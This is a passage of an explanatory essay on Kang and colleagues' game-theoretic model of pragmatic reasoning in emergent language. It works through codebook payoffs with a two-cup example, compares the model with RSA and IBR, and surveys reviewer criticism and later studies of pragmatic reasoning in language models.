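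This is partly because the speaker network computes its message from the target alone. The listener network compares the message with both candidates. In the cup example, the speaker is as likely to call the cream cup "white" beside a white cup as beside a red one. Kang and colleagues then freeze the speaker's and listener's habits, S₀ and L₀, and add reasoning about the present case as a separate stage.

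### Parikh's games of partial information

The reasoning stage builds on a kind of game that Prashant Parikh introduced to explain how people resolve ambiguity. *Communication, Meaning, and Interpretation* (Parikh 2000) uses the sentence "Every ten minutes a man gets mugged in New York." It could mean that some man or other gets mugged, or that the same man gets mugged every time. Suppose both players give the ordinary meaning a probability of 0.9. They each get 10 if the listener understands and −10 if he doesn't. The speaker could instead use a longer sentence with only one meaning, but the extra effort reduces the payoff to 7.

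In one equilibrium, she uses the short sentence for the ordinary meaning and a long one for the strange meaning, which gives each player 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7 on average. In another, she uses a long sentence for the ordinary meaning and the short one for the strange meaning, and each player gets 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3 on average. Parikh assumes that people play the equilibrium that is better for both.

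The speaker's strategy in this game includes what she would say if she meant the strange thing, even when she doesn't. To work out what she means, the listener has to consider what else she could have said and when she would have said it.

Parikh concedes that choosing the better equilibrium needs some justification. If both players are in the worse one, neither gains by switching alone, so they would have to switch together, which requires more than individual rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Optimality-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to Implicature* (2006) describes other ways to reach the same choice, including models of evolution in which a population ends up at the better equilibrium.

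Kang and colleagues keep Parikh's complete strategies and his preference for the equilibrium that suits both players, but they replace effort with habit in the payoffs. Effort can't explain the choice of word in the cups example, since "pale" is no harder to say than "white". In Parikh's example both players get the same payoff, so they always agree on which equilibrium is better. Kang and colleagues give the two players different payoffs, so a speaker and a listener who each have their own habits may disagree.

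### Codebooks and payoffs

With 17 symbols there are about 1.4 million possible five-symbol messages, so Kang and colleagues first make a shortlist for each candidate. They add the speaker's messages for that candidate, starting with the most likely, until the list covers 75% of what the speaker would send, and discard the rest.

A speaker's strategy, s, is a complete codebook, with one message for each candidate from that candidate's shortlist. A listener's strategy, l, is a codebook too, with one candidate for every message on any of the shortlists. If the two codebooks would convey every candidate correctly, the payoffs are

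speaker: S₀(s(c₁) | c₁) × S₀(s(c₂) | c₂) × … over all the candidates

listener: L₀(l(m₁) | m₁, C) × L₀(l(m₂) | m₂, C) × … over all the shortlisted messages

If even one candidate would go wrong, both players get 0.

Suppose the players with the two cups have these habits:

| | "white" | "pale" |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, when she wants A (white) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Speaker, when she wants B (cream) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
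| Listener hands over A | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Listener hands over B | 0.45 | 0.55 |

If both do what they do most often, she says "white" for either cup and he hands over A, so she gets the right cup half the time.

Neither "white" nor "pale" covers 75% by itself for either cup, so both words are on both shortlists. Each player has four codebooks, which makes 16 pairs. The speaker's payoff comes first in each cell:

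| She says for A, for B | He always gives A | A on "white", B on "pale" | B on "white", A on "pale" | He always gives B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "white", "white" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| "white", "pale" | 0, 0 | 0.28, 0.3025 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| "pale", "white" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.18, 0.2025 | 0, 0 |
| "pale", "pale" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The ordinary code gives the speaker a payoff of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the listener 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. The reversed code gives her 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and him 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. Both codes are equilibria, but both players do better with the ordinary one. She therefore says "pale" to ask for the cream cup, although she would usually call it "white", and he understands her every time.

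Kang and colleagues call the rule that picks this pair GameTable. If there is only one equilibrium, the players use it. If there are several, they use the Pareto-dominant one, which is at least as good for each player as every other equilibrium and better for at least one player. Kang and colleagues assume that both players know this rule without having agreed on it beforehand.

### How much habit does it take?

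Let x be the probability that the speaker says "white" for A, and y the probability that she says it for B. The ordinary code gives her a payoff of x(1 − y), and the reversed code gives her (1 − x)y. The difference is x − y, which is positive whenever she says "white" more often for A than for B, even if she usually says it for both. Similarly, the listener prefers the ordinary code whenever he is more likely to hand over A on hearing "white" than on hearing "pale".

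The size of the difference doesn't matter. If she said "white" 61% of the time for A and 60% for B, and he had an equally slight tendency in the same direction, they would still communicate perfectly, because the game turns a slight tendency into a firm rule.

Parikh's games have a similar tendency. *Game-Theoretic Approaches to Pragmatics* (Benz and Stevens, 2018), a review of the field, lists several reasons why such games have become less prominent. One is that they predict a difference in meaning wherever two phrases differ in effort. But real languages have near-synonyms that people use more or less interchangeably. Another reason is that researchers want to know how people reason their way to an equilibrium, as well as which one they reach. GameTable doesn't explain that reasoning either, since it compares finished codebooks.

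The comparison also requires each player to know the other's habits. Suppose the listener leans towards A on "white", but the speaker thinks he leans towards B. She then believes they prefer different codes, finds no Pareto-dominant equilibrium and picks a word at random, while he follows ordinary English, so they again succeed half the time. In the published reviews of *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language* (2020) from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer wanted more emphasis on this requirement, and another called perfect knowledge of the other player a very strong assumption. Accuracy fell when Kang and colleagues tested the method with imperfect knowledge.

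### When speaker and listener lean different ways

Now suppose the speaker was right about the listener. When she says "white", he hands over A with probability 0.45 and B with probability 0.55. When she says "pale", these probabilities are reversed. Her habits are the same as before.

| Code | Speaker | Listener |
|---|---|---|
| "white" for A, "pale" for B | 0.28 | 0.2025 |
| "pale" for A, "white" for B | 0.18 | 0.3025 |

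She prefers ordinary English and he prefers the reverse. Both would much rather use either code than misunderstand each other, but each wants the other to adapt. Hasida calls an equilibrium Pareto-optimal if no other equilibrium is better in this sense, and here both codes pass that test. Kang and colleagues use the terms "Pareto equilibrium" and "Pareto optimal equilibrium", but they must mean a Pareto-dominant one, because they allow for games that have equilibria but no Pareto equilibrium. In any such game, at least one equilibrium would pass Hasida's test. Since neither code is dominant here, GameTable has the players act at random, and the listener hands over the right cup half the time.

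Kang and colleagues consider only fixed codebooks, not strategies that choose between codebooks at random. Randomizing wouldn't help here. This game has an equilibrium in which each player mixes the two codes in the proportions that make the other indifferent, but the players then understand each other only 48% of the time.

The conflict arises because each player's payoff reflects only that player's own habits. If both received the product of the two payoffs instead, ordinary English would give each of them 0.28 × 0.2025 = 0.0567 and the reverse would give 0.18 × 0.3025 = 0.0545, so they would agree on ordinary English. They could then get stuck only if the two products were exactly equal. This may be no less realistic, since people who are trying to help each other often adjust to what the other person finds natural, as when someone uses simpler words with a foreigner or a child.

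### A third word

Kang and colleagues instead use a second rule, GameTable-sequential. It starts in the same way as GameTable. If there is no Pareto-dominant equilibrium, the players look for a word that stands for the same candidate in every equilibrium where the speaker uses it. If the speaker wants that candidate, she uses the word, and the listener knows what it means even though they haven't settled on a code.

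Suppose the speaker sometimes calls the cream cup "ivory", but never the white one. For B, she now says "white" with probability 0.40, "pale" with 0.32 and "ivory" with 0.28. The first two add up to only 0.72, so "ivory" makes the shortlist for B. On hearing it, the listener hands over B with probability 0.9. All the other habits are the same as in the case of conflict. There are now three equilibria in which they understand each other:

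| She says for A | She says for B | Speaker | Listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| "white" | "pale" | 0.224 | 0.182 |
| "pale" | "white" | 0.120 | 0.272 |
| "white" | "ivory" | 0.196 | 0.223 |

A code with "pale" for A and "ivory" for B would also work, but it isn't an equilibrium. The listener would by habit take the unused word "white" to mean B, so the speaker would do better to call B "white" than "ivory".

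None of the three is best for both players. "White" means the white cup in two of them and the cream cup in the other, and the meaning of "pale" also varies. "Ivory" means the cream cup wherever the speaker uses it. So if she wants the cream cup, she says "ivory" and gets it. If she wants the white cup, no word reliably means it, and both players act at random. If she is equally likely to want either cup, she gets the right one 75% of the time.

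They could do better with one more step of reasoning. A speaker who wanted B would have said "ivory", so a listener who hears "white" or "pale" could conclude that she wants A. People make the same inference when they reach for the cream cup on hearing "pale". The rule as Kang and colleagues state it doesn't include this step. Even without it, GameTable-sequential was the most accurate method they tested.

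### Equilibria that pay nothing

The table for the two cups has other equilibria besides the two useful codes. If the speaker says "white" for either cup and the listener always hands over A, both get 0, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. This is babbling again, but now getting the right cup half the time earns them nothing. Four of the 16 strategy pairs are equilibria of this kind.

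They do no harm to GameTable, because any useful code is better for both players. But they would seriously damage GameTable-sequential. Suppose the speaker now uses her words a little more freely and calls the white cup "white" with probability 0.45, "pale" with 0.29 and "ivory" with 0.26. "Ivory" is now on both shortlists. There are still three useful equilibria, which pair the words with the cups as before, and "ivory" still means B in each. But there is also an equilibrium in which she says "ivory" for either cup and he always hands over A. If the players counted it, "ivory" would no longer have a single meaning, and they would have no safe word.

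The same would happen to any word on both shortlists. The rule could therefore recognise only words that the speaker never considers for the other candidate, and the players would hardly need game theory to interpret them.

Kang and colleagues say they use all the Nash equilibria, but they also tell the players to act at random if there are none. That instruction makes sense only if they leave out equilibria with payoffs of 0, because otherwise there is always at least one equilibrium. If at least one code works, the working pair of codebooks with the highest product of the two payoffs is an equilibrium, since a player who could do better by changing codebooks alone would also raise the product. If no code works, every payoff is 0 and every pair is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing codebooks.

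### Success before habit

Since any working code has a payoff above 0 and any failure has a payoff of exactly 0, no player ever risks a misunderstanding to use more natural words. Game theorists often make a similar assumption about effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the penalty for a long message small enough that succeeding with a long message is always better than failing with a short one. A later model, in *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023), does allow a trade-off between being understood and sounding natural.

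The shortlist, however, involves a trade-off of its own before the game begins. Suppose the speaker says "white" for A with probability 0.80 and for B with probability 0.76, and "pale" the rest of the time. Each shortlist then contains only "white", so she can't signal which cup she means, and the players act at random. If the probability for B falls from 0.76 to 0.74, "pale" joins the shortlist for B, which leaves exactly one working code, and the players succeed every time. This holds even if the listener's habit is to hand over A on "pale" 95% of the time, because he would get nothing by following it. The 75% limit is a practical choice, and people surely don't have such a sharp boundary between words they would consider and words they wouldn't.

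The payoff also gives no credit for partial success. Suppose the speaker may want any of three cups but has only two words. The players could use a code that conveys two of the cups correctly and gives up on the third, and they would succeed two times out of three. But their payoff would be 0, the same as if they got everything wrong, so they have no reason to choose that code. Instead they act at random and succeed one time in three. A NeurIPS reviewer raised this point, asking whether a working code existed in every case that Kang and colleagues tested. With two candidates, the problem arises only when both shortlists consist of the same single word.

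For the same reason, the habit payoffs don't depend on how likely each candidate is. They would be the same whether the speaker wanted the white cup nine times in ten or wanted each cup equally often. Parikh's players, by contrast, save the short sentence for the meaning that comes up nine times in ten. Leaving out likelihood is harmless in Kang and colleagues' tests, where both candidates are equally likely, but in ordinary talk some meanings are much more common than others.

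### Words that nobody says

When the speaker wants the white cup and says "white", her payoff still depends on the word she would have used for the cream one. In the example with "ivory", she gets 0.224 if that word is "pale" and 0.196 if it is "ivory", although she says neither. It makes sense for Parikh to have the speaker plan for both cases, because the listener has to consider both. It is less clear why she should care how natural a word is if she isn't going to say it.

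An average over the cups would be easier to defend than a product, since it would measure how natural her words are over many requests. With a product, one very unnatural word can give a whole codebook a low score. For example, a codebook whose two words have habit probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a product of 0.09, while one whose two words are both at 0.4 has a product of 0.16. The average favours the first codebook, by 0.5 to 0.4.

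The listener's payoff also includes factors for words that the speaker wouldn't use for either cup. With "white" for A and "pale" for B, he gets 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.182, where the 0.9 is for what he would do if he heard "ivory". He can follow his habit there because his reading of an unused word can't cause a misunderstanding. The speaker's payoff has no factors for unused words.

These unused words can change which code he likes best. With every word counted, his three payoffs are 0.182, 0.272 and 0.223, so he prefers "pale" for A and "white" for B. If only the words in use counted, they would be 0.2025, 0.3025 and 0.405, and he would prefer the code with "ivory", the word he finds clearest. Kang and colleagues count every word, so their payoff rewards him for keeping his habits across the whole vocabulary. Without the unused words, it would reward him for hearing words he finds easy to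 interpret, which seems closer to what a listener would want from a conversation.

### The size of the search

To fill in the whole table, a program has to consider every pair of codebooks. With |M| messages and |C| candidates, there are up to

|M|^|C| × |C|^|M|

pairs. The first factor counts the speaker's codebooks and the second counts the listener's. Two words and two cups give 4 × 4 = 16. Five messages and two candidates give 25 × 32 = 800, which is no trouble for a computer. Ten messages and five candidates give 100,000 × 9,765,625, or about 10¹². Models in which speaker and listener reason about each other in rounds need only about |M| × |C| calculations per round, which is 10 in the smaller case and 50 in the larger.

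A program can avoid most of this work by searching only the speaker's codebooks. If her codebook has a different word for each candidate, it determines the listener's best reply, apart from ties. He reads the words she uses as she means them and every other word by habit. For each such codebook, the program checks whether she would gain by switching to another word that he reads the same way. There are at most 20 such codebooks for five messages and two candidates, and 30,240 for ten messages and five candidates.

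The number of codebooks still grows quickly. With 50 messages and five candidates, there are about 254 million, and in a natural language nobody could list all the sentences a speaker might use. Kang and colleagues reply that shortlists are usually short in their setting. For longer messages, they suggest applying the game to one piece of the message at a time, as other researchers have already done with reasoning in rounds.

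## Does it work better than reasoning in rounds?

GameTable and GameTable-sequential compare complete codebooks and look for an equilibrium. In their main rivals, which don't use a table of codebooks, the speaker starts from habit and adjusts to what the listener would do. In most of them, the listener then adjusts to the speaker, and so on in rounds. Kang and colleagues tested several of these models against their own.

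### A speaker who adjusts to a passive listener

In the simplest rival, only the speaker reasons. Jacob Andreas and Dan Klein proposed a model of this kind in 2016, and Kang and colleagues call their version SampleL. A speaker who wants the candidate c sends the message m with the highest value of

S₀(m | c)^λ × L₀(c | m)^(1−λ)

S₀ and L₀ are the speaker's and listener's habits, as before, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the speaker cares about keeping to her habits. The listener picks each candidate as often as he would by habit, without any reasoning.

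In the two-cup case, with the habits from the first example, the speaker says "white" 70% of the time for the white cup (A) and 60% of the time for the cream cup (B). The listener hands over A 55% of the time on "white" and B 55% of the time on "pale". When the speaker wants B and λ is ½, "white" scores 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27 and "pale" scores 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. She therefore says "white" for both cups and gets the right cup half the time. She switches to "pale" for B only if λ is below about a third, and even then she gets the right cup only 55% of the time, because the listener still follows his habits.

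In a variant called ArgmaxL, the listener always responds to a word with the cup he most often hands over for it. The speaker then uses her most habitual word among those that will get her the right cup. She says "white" for A and "pale" for B, the cream cup, and they succeed every time. But suppose he leaned slightly towards A on "pale" too, handing it over 52% of the time. Then no word would get her B. GameTable would still work because its listener also reasons, so he can use the small difference between how strongly he leans towards A on "white" and on "pale".

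### Graded updating

The best-known model in which both players reason is the rational speech act model, or RSA. In the standard version, which Goodman and Frank set out, the reasoning starts from literal meaning. An imaginary literal listener rules out whatever would make the speaker's words false and otherwise keeps his initial beliefs. The speaker chooses the word u for the situation w with a probability proportional to

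exp(α × log P(w | u))

Here P(w | u) is the probability the literal listener gives to w after hearing u, and α measures how strongly the speaker favours the more informative word. The real listener then infers w from u by considering what such a speaker would say for each possible w.

Suppose "white" is true only of cup A and "pale" is true of both A and B. A literal listener who hears "pale" thinks the cups equally likely. With α = 1, a speaker who wants A says "white" two times out of three, and one who wants B always says "pale". A listener who knows this and hears "pale" gives B a probability of 75%. With α = 4, that probability rises to 94%.

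Frank and Goodman tested this model by asking people to split 100 dollars in bets among the shapes a speaker might mean, or among the words she might use. The average bets correlated strongly with the model's predictions. Later studies tested how many rounds of reasoning people go through. According to Goodman and Frank's review, participants mostly did no better than chance when the answer required more rounds than the cups example, though a more complex experiment found signs of deeper reasoning in about 15% of people.

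Kang and colleagues start from habits instead of literal truth. In each round, they update the speaker and then the listener:

Sₖ₊₁(m | t) ∝ Lₖ(t | m) × S₀(m | t)

Lₖ₊₁(t | m) ∝ Sₖ₊₁(m | t)

The sign ∝ means that the values are rescaled to add up to 1. The speaker's original habits enter every round, while the listener's enter only the first. For the cups, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | She says "white" for A | She says "pale" for B | He hands over A on "white" | He hands over B on "pale" |
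|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

In the second round, the speaker still says "pale" for the cream cup just under half the time. From the third round, she prefers "pale", so if both players always make their most likely choice, they understand each other every time. But RSA never quite reaches the ordinary code. However long the rounds continue, she still calls the cream cup "white" 20% of the time. If her habit had been stronger, so that she started by saying "white" for the white cup 90% of the time and for the cream cup 80%, she would still end up saying it for the cream cup 60% of the time, and "pale" would never become her first choice.

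### Keeping only the best option

In the iterated best response model, or IBR, a player always takes the option they find best, even if it is only slightly better than the rest. Franke developed the model in *Quantity implicatures, exhaustive interpretation, and rational conversation*, partly because looking for the best equilibrium doesn't rule out reversed English. Kang and colleagues put habits into the payoffs, while Franke starts the reasoning from conventional meaning. The least sophisticated speaker says anything true, the least sophisticated listener takes words literally, and each further level is a best reply to the level below. Franke borrows the idea of levels from experimental economics, where most people who are new to a game seem to reason for one or two rounds.

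In Kang and colleagues' version, the speaker sends the message with the highest Lₖ(t | m) × S₀(m | t), and the listener picks the candidate for which she is most likely to send it. This fails immediately with the cups. For B, she again compares 0.27 for "white" with 0.22 for "pale", but now she always says "white", as she does for A. The listener then expects "white" for both cups and "pale" for neither, so the formula gives him no reason to choose one cup over the other when he hears either word.

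The next step depends on how the listener chooses when he is undecided, which the formula doesn't specify. If he tosses a coin, the speaker sees no advantage in "pale" and keeps saying "white" for both cups. If he returns to his habitual probabilities, they are back where they began and she makes the same choice again. In both cases they are stuck, and she gets the right cup half the time. But if he chooses the cup he most often chooses by habit, he hands over A when she says "white" and B when she says "pale". She can then get the cream cup only by saying "pale", so they reach the ordinary code and stay there.

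With that last rule, IBR can also succeed where GameTable fails. In the earlier example of conflict, the speaker preferred ordinary English. The listener leaned towards B on "white" and A on "pale", and preferred the reversed code. IBR leads them to the reversed code, because the speaker adapts to what the listener does when undecided. RSA leads them towards ordinary English, because the speaker's habits enter every round and outweigh the listener's. In the fourth round, she comes to prefer "pale" for the cream cup. The disagreement doesn't stop either method, because neither depends on finding a code that both players prefer.

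Franke also needs a rule for messages that nobody expects, which he calls surprise messages. His listener takes them literally. Franke has a matching rule for a speaker who can't get her meaning across with any message, and one of his main results relies on it. "You may take an apple or a pear" normally means that you may choose either, though literally it means only that at least one of them is allowed. In one of Franke's derivations, the first listener takes "You may take an apple" to mean that only apples are allowed, and likewise for pears. He takes the sentence with "or" to mean that only one kind is allowed, without knowing which. A speaker who would allow either fruit then has no sentence that conveys this, so Franke has her pick one of the three at random. Since no other speaker would still use the sentence with "or", the next listener concludes that he may choose either fruit.

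Schwarz, in *RSA vs IBR*, objects that this argument fails if the speaker even slightly prefers a shorter sentence, or if she can say nothing. An RSA version of the argument needs equally specific assumptions. Schwarz also finds it odd that IBR listeners must choose an interpretation. If a teacher says that some students passed, a listener may become two-thirds confident that not all of them did, but he has no reason to act as if he were certain. In RSA, he can stay unsure. This objection is weaker in a reference game, where the listener has to hand over one cup or the other.

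People don't seem to reason in the all-or-nothing way that IBR describes. In two experiments on referring to objects, Degen and Franke found that people did better as listeners than as speakers when the task needed complex reasoning, but worse when it needed simpler reasoning. Standard IBR doesn't predict this asymmetry. But Franke says the model describes an idealised competence, and that it would be "ludicrous" to think people calculate every implication this way.

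### The experiment with coloured objects

Kang and colleagues tested all these methods on the neural networks they had trained. They used each of 1,000 new objects as the target once, paired it with another object drawn at random, and repeated the test five times. They also looked separately at about 200 hard pairs, whose objects had the same or a similar colour. Every method used the same shortlists of messages, and each network had access to the other's exact habits.

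| Method | Right picks, all pairs | Right picks, hard pairs | Speaker's habit score | Listener's habit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit alone | 90.1% | 53.0% | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| ArgmaxL | 90.6% | 56.6% | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| RSA | 93.1% | 62.0% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| IBR | 95.6% | 80.6% | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| GameTable | 94.9% | 74.6% | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| GameTable-sequential | 98.8% | 94.0% | 0.36 | 0.68 |

The habit scores are for the hard pairs. They are the average probability, under the original habits, of the speaker's messages and the listener's picks. The RSA and IBR figures come from running the rounds until nothing changes.

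Most of the difference between methods comes from the hard pairs. Habit alone was right about 99% of the time on the other pairs but did little better than guessing on the hard ones. In training, the networks had learned some useful distinctions that they hardly used. For example, by habit the speaker sent the letters "okccc" for almost every yellow or white object. With GameTable-sequential, it sent "okdcc" for some white objects and "okncc" for some yellow ones on the right-hand side. These rarer messages served the same purpose as "pale" for the cream cup.

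Reasoning by the speaker alone hardly helped. Kang and colleagues found that the speaker sometimes sent a useful new message, but the listener reacted much as it did to the usual one. When the speaker ignored its own habits entirely (SampleL with λ = 0), its habit score fell to 0.23, and accuracy rose only to 54.8%.

IBR did much better than RSA. After only two rounds it had reached 80.6%, while RSA was at 55.9%. Kang and colleagues conclude that firm choices are an advantage in this game. They cite other researchers' finding that RSA's updates maximise a mixture of success, habit and variety in the messages, so a speaker who gives more weight to success becomes more decisive. The cups show the same effect, since RSA's speaker still sometimes calls the cream cup "white". The exact formula may matter too. In the first version of the paper, from June 2020, Kang and colleagues multiplied by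 the speaker's probabilities from the previous round instead of her original habits, and RSA reached only 55.1%.

GameTable's lower score is consistent with the players having to guess between the two objects when their preferences conflict. If GameTable never fails when it finds a code that suits both players best, a score of 74.6% implies that it found one for only about half of the hard pairs. By the same calculation, GameTable-sequential found one for 88% of them. Looking for a message with one meaning in every equilibrium therefore resolved most of the pairs on which the players disagreed.

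The most accurate method in the table also kept least to the speaker's habits. Kang and colleagues accept this, saying that the players give up consistency for success, and that the result is less like a normal cooperative conversation and more like reaching any consensus at all. This is awkward for a method whose payoffs were meant to reward natural speech, but its extra step depends only on what a message means in the various equilibria, not on how natural it is.

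The habit scores also exaggerate the difference between methods, because Kang and colleagues averaged them over successful rounds only. If a pair can be told apart only with an unusual message, a method that succeeds on it adds a low score to its average, while a method that fails gets no score for that pair. Comparing scores only on pairs that every method got right would show how much naturalness each one gives up.

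### When each knows the other only by experience

People have no direct access to each other's habits, and Kang and colleagues ran a second test to see how much this matters. Each network learned to imitate the other from 100,000 rounds of examples, and then used this imitation in its reasoning. On the hard pairs, the results were:

| Method | Exact knowledge | Learned imitation | Loss in points |
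|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 62.0% | 54.3% | 7.7 |
| IBR | 80.6% | 68.6% | 12.0 |
| GameTable | 74.6% | 58.1% | 16.5 |
| GameTable-sequential | 94.0% | 69.9% | 24.1 |

GameTable-sequential's lead over IBR shrank from 13.4 points to 1.3, which is less than the typical variation between runs. Kang and colleagues write that small errors in the imitations "substantially hamper" the methods, but also that IBR and GameTable-sequential are "fairly robust", and they call the new model robust again in their conclusion. The description fits IBR better, since GameTable-sequential lost more points than any other method, and more than half of its advantage over guessing. It was robust only in that it still did clearly better than habit alone, and at least as well as the other methods.

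The errors may have been larger than they look. Kang and colleagues measured how faithful the imitations were by cosine similarity, which is 100% when two sets of probabilities are in the same proportions, and the averages were about 97%. In the cups example, the listener hands over A on "white" with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45. If the speaker had these two numbers the wrong way round, the similarity would still be 98%, but she would be wrong about which one he is more likely to hand over, which is enough to make GameTable fail. An average of 97% therefore doesn't show that the imitations were good on the hard pairs, where the probabilities were close together.

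### What the reviewers questioned

All four NeurIPS reviewers eventually recommended accepting the paper, and the conference chose it for a short "spotlight" presentation. The most critical reviewer raised their score from 4 to 6 after reading Kang and colleagues' reply. That reviewer still thought learned imitation did little to relax the assumption of perfect knowledge, but couldn't suggest a better test, since networks trained separately from scratch would probably end up with different languages.

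This reviewer also asked what high accuracy proves when each player can work out exactly what the other will do. Kang and colleagues replied that the players can't agree on a private code beforehand. They share only general principles of reasoning, so it is worth testing how far each one takes them. This is a reasonable defence of comparing the methods with one another, but 94% is not an estimate of what people or machines could achieve in conversation, and the paper itself calls GameTable-sequential an upper bound.

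The comparison also changes two things at once. As the reviewer pointed out, RSA and IBR implicitly maximise their own payoffs, which may differ from GameTable's, and they approach an equilibrium step by step instead of calculating it exactly. We can't tell from the experiment which difference accounts for the results. A fairer test would give every method the same payoff and vary only how the players look for the equilibrium.

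The reviewer suspected that RSA had done badly because the listener chose objects at random, weighted by its final probabilities. Kang and colleagues replied that the listener had always chosen the most likely object, and that RSA still didn't beat IBR. After a complaint that the text seemed to imply reasoning during training, they revised it to state that the reasoning happens after training.

Another reviewer asked why sticking to habits matters if the listener understands the speaker anyway. The reply was that people usually prefer common words to obscure ones. That is a good reason to include the habit payoff in a model of people. It is less clear why the payoff should apply to two neural networks, and no listener in the experiment finds an unusual message tiresome or slow to understand.

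The recommendation to accept Kang and colleagues' paper included praise for its use of explicit equilibria but also a request for more discussion of the language itself. In their reply, Kang and colleagues had offered a measure of whether similar objects get similar messages. This measure rose with GameTable-sequential in five of the six colour groups they listed, by 0.03 to 0.21, and fell slightly in the sixth. The critical reviewer, not knowing the starting scores, was unsure whether these changes were substantial.

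### A test in StarCraft

Kang and colleagues also tried pragmatic reasoning in StarCraft II, a computer game in which armies fight each other. Three allied units, each with its own network, fought four enemies and sent each other strings of numbers about what they observed. During the test, some of these numbers were lost at random. In the pragmatic version, the speaker and listener both had a rough estimate of each number, so the speaker sent only the difference from that estimate and the listener added it back. If a difference was lost, the listener still had the estimate. As more numbers went missing, units using this method won more often than units without it.

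This is a sensible way to protect messages, but it hardly tests the model with the cups. There are no shortlists or codebooks, and the players don't have to choose between equilibria because the solution is fixed in advance. Kang and colleagues also say that consistency with earlier language habits is not important in this setting. The critical reviewer asked how realistic the random losses were and was still not convinced that the result mattered in practice.

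### When language models supply the habits

One reviewer doubted whether the ranking of methods would hold in natural language. Large language models now make part of this easier to study because they can generate things a speaker might say and estimate how a listener would interpret them. Researchers no longer have to write down language habits by hand or train them from scratch.

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests this with a party game. The speaker sees a scale between two opposites and a target number from 0 to 100, then gives a short clue to help the listener guess the number. For example, when the target was 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), people given the clue "early winter" guessed 76 on average. The model first generates 32 candidate clues. It then weights each by the probability that a speaker would give it times the probability that a listener would guess the target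 from it. The first round of Kang and colleagues' RSA uses the same product.

The method clearly improved the clues. The table shows how far guesses were from the target, on average, over 100 problems, with clues by the language model Qwen3 32B or by people:

| Who guessed | Model's ordinary clues | Model's clues chosen with RSA | People's clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5 | 11.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 9.9 |

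Having the model reason in writing before giving a clue helped less than RSA did, and combining the two gave the best clues by a small margin. The model's clues look better than people's when Qwen3 is the listener, but they are still worse when people are the listeners, and the gain from RSA is then only about half as large. This is unsurprising, because the speaker chose its clues by using a language model to predict how a listener would react. The networks that had only imitations of each other had a similar mismatch.

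A speaker's reasoning helped here because 32 different clues on a scale from hot to cold can lead the listener to very different guesses. It did almost nothing for Kang and colleagues because their listener reacted in nearly the same way to every message on the shortlist, so the speaker's choice made little difference.

RSA did not significantly improve the model's guesses when it was the listener. The most likely explanation, according to *On the Same Wavelength?*, is that the model already gave too much probability to one narrow range of numbers, so further updating could change little. Giving it better or worse alternative clues made almost no difference. Without help, the larger models also guessed about as accurately as people, and their written reasoning often compared alternative clues unprompted.

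Irony is harder, because the listener has to consider that the speaker may mean the opposite of what they say. *(RSA)²* (2025) adds the speaker's rhetorical strategy to what the listener infers. When the speaker was being ironic, a literal listener built on a language model gave the correct meaning a probability of only 0.48, while listeners that allowed for irony gave it more than 0.8. But those listeners were also more likely to interpret sincere remarks as ironic. The best of them gave the correct meaning of sincere remarks a probability of 0.77, compared with 0.95 for the literal listener. Whether allowing for irony improves accuracy overall depends on how often people are ironic, and the test used equal numbers of ironic and sincere remarks.

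*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of reasoning into training. It uses a reference game in which the speaker names one feature of the target at a time, and both players earn more if the listener identifies the target in fewer turns. If the speaker says "circle", a listener who expects her to choose the most helpful feature can rule out everything that isn't a circle, and some circles too. The training method also accounts for how each player's behaviour will change what the other learns. It improved strategic reasoning in both language models tested, including in games that weren't part of the training.

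*PragReST* (2026) trains a language model on examples it generates itself, so that it learns to work out what a speaker means by considering what else she could have said. This made the model better at understanding implied meanings. But a version trained the same way without the instruction to consider alternatives also did better than the original model, so some of the benefit comes from practice with implied meanings.

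Good individual messages may not be enough when several people speak at once. In *CRAFT*, Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026) gave three language models different views of a block structure and had them instruct a fourth, which built it. In theory, each speaker should weigh its usual way of talking against what the builder will understand, as in the models above, but should also allow for what the other two have said. The study tested 15 models, and a language model that graded the messages rated those from the leading commercial models higher on average than those from the smaller open ones. Yet the commercial models' teams completed less of the structure, averaging 39% progress against 53%. Speakers that made the fullest use of their own view tended to ask the builder to remove blocks, and the team used up its turns on corrections.

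All these methods need a good model of the listener, and the most direct way to improve one is to watch real listeners. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) starts from the finding that models that handle both images and text often describe an object in unnecessary detail and still fail to single it out. It trains such a model as a speaker, paired with a listener model that predicts where people's eyes would move as they hear each word. Rewarding the speaker for words that guide the search taught it to refer to objects much more effectively than rewarding it only for the listener's final choice. Gaze can show which word caused a misunderstanding, whereas Kang and colleagues' payoffs are the same for every misunderstanding.

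## Is keeping to habit really a belief-dependent motive?

A speaker may call a cream cup "white" because the word comes to mind quickly. Her choice then doesn't depend on who is listening or what he expects. But she may also say "white" because her listener expects it, and then she should choose another word when his expectation changes. Kang and colleagues describe their payoffs in the second way, as reflecting "prior beliefs about the strategies", but their mathematics would work just as well if speakers kept to habit only because it was easier.

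### Fixed habits and settled beliefs

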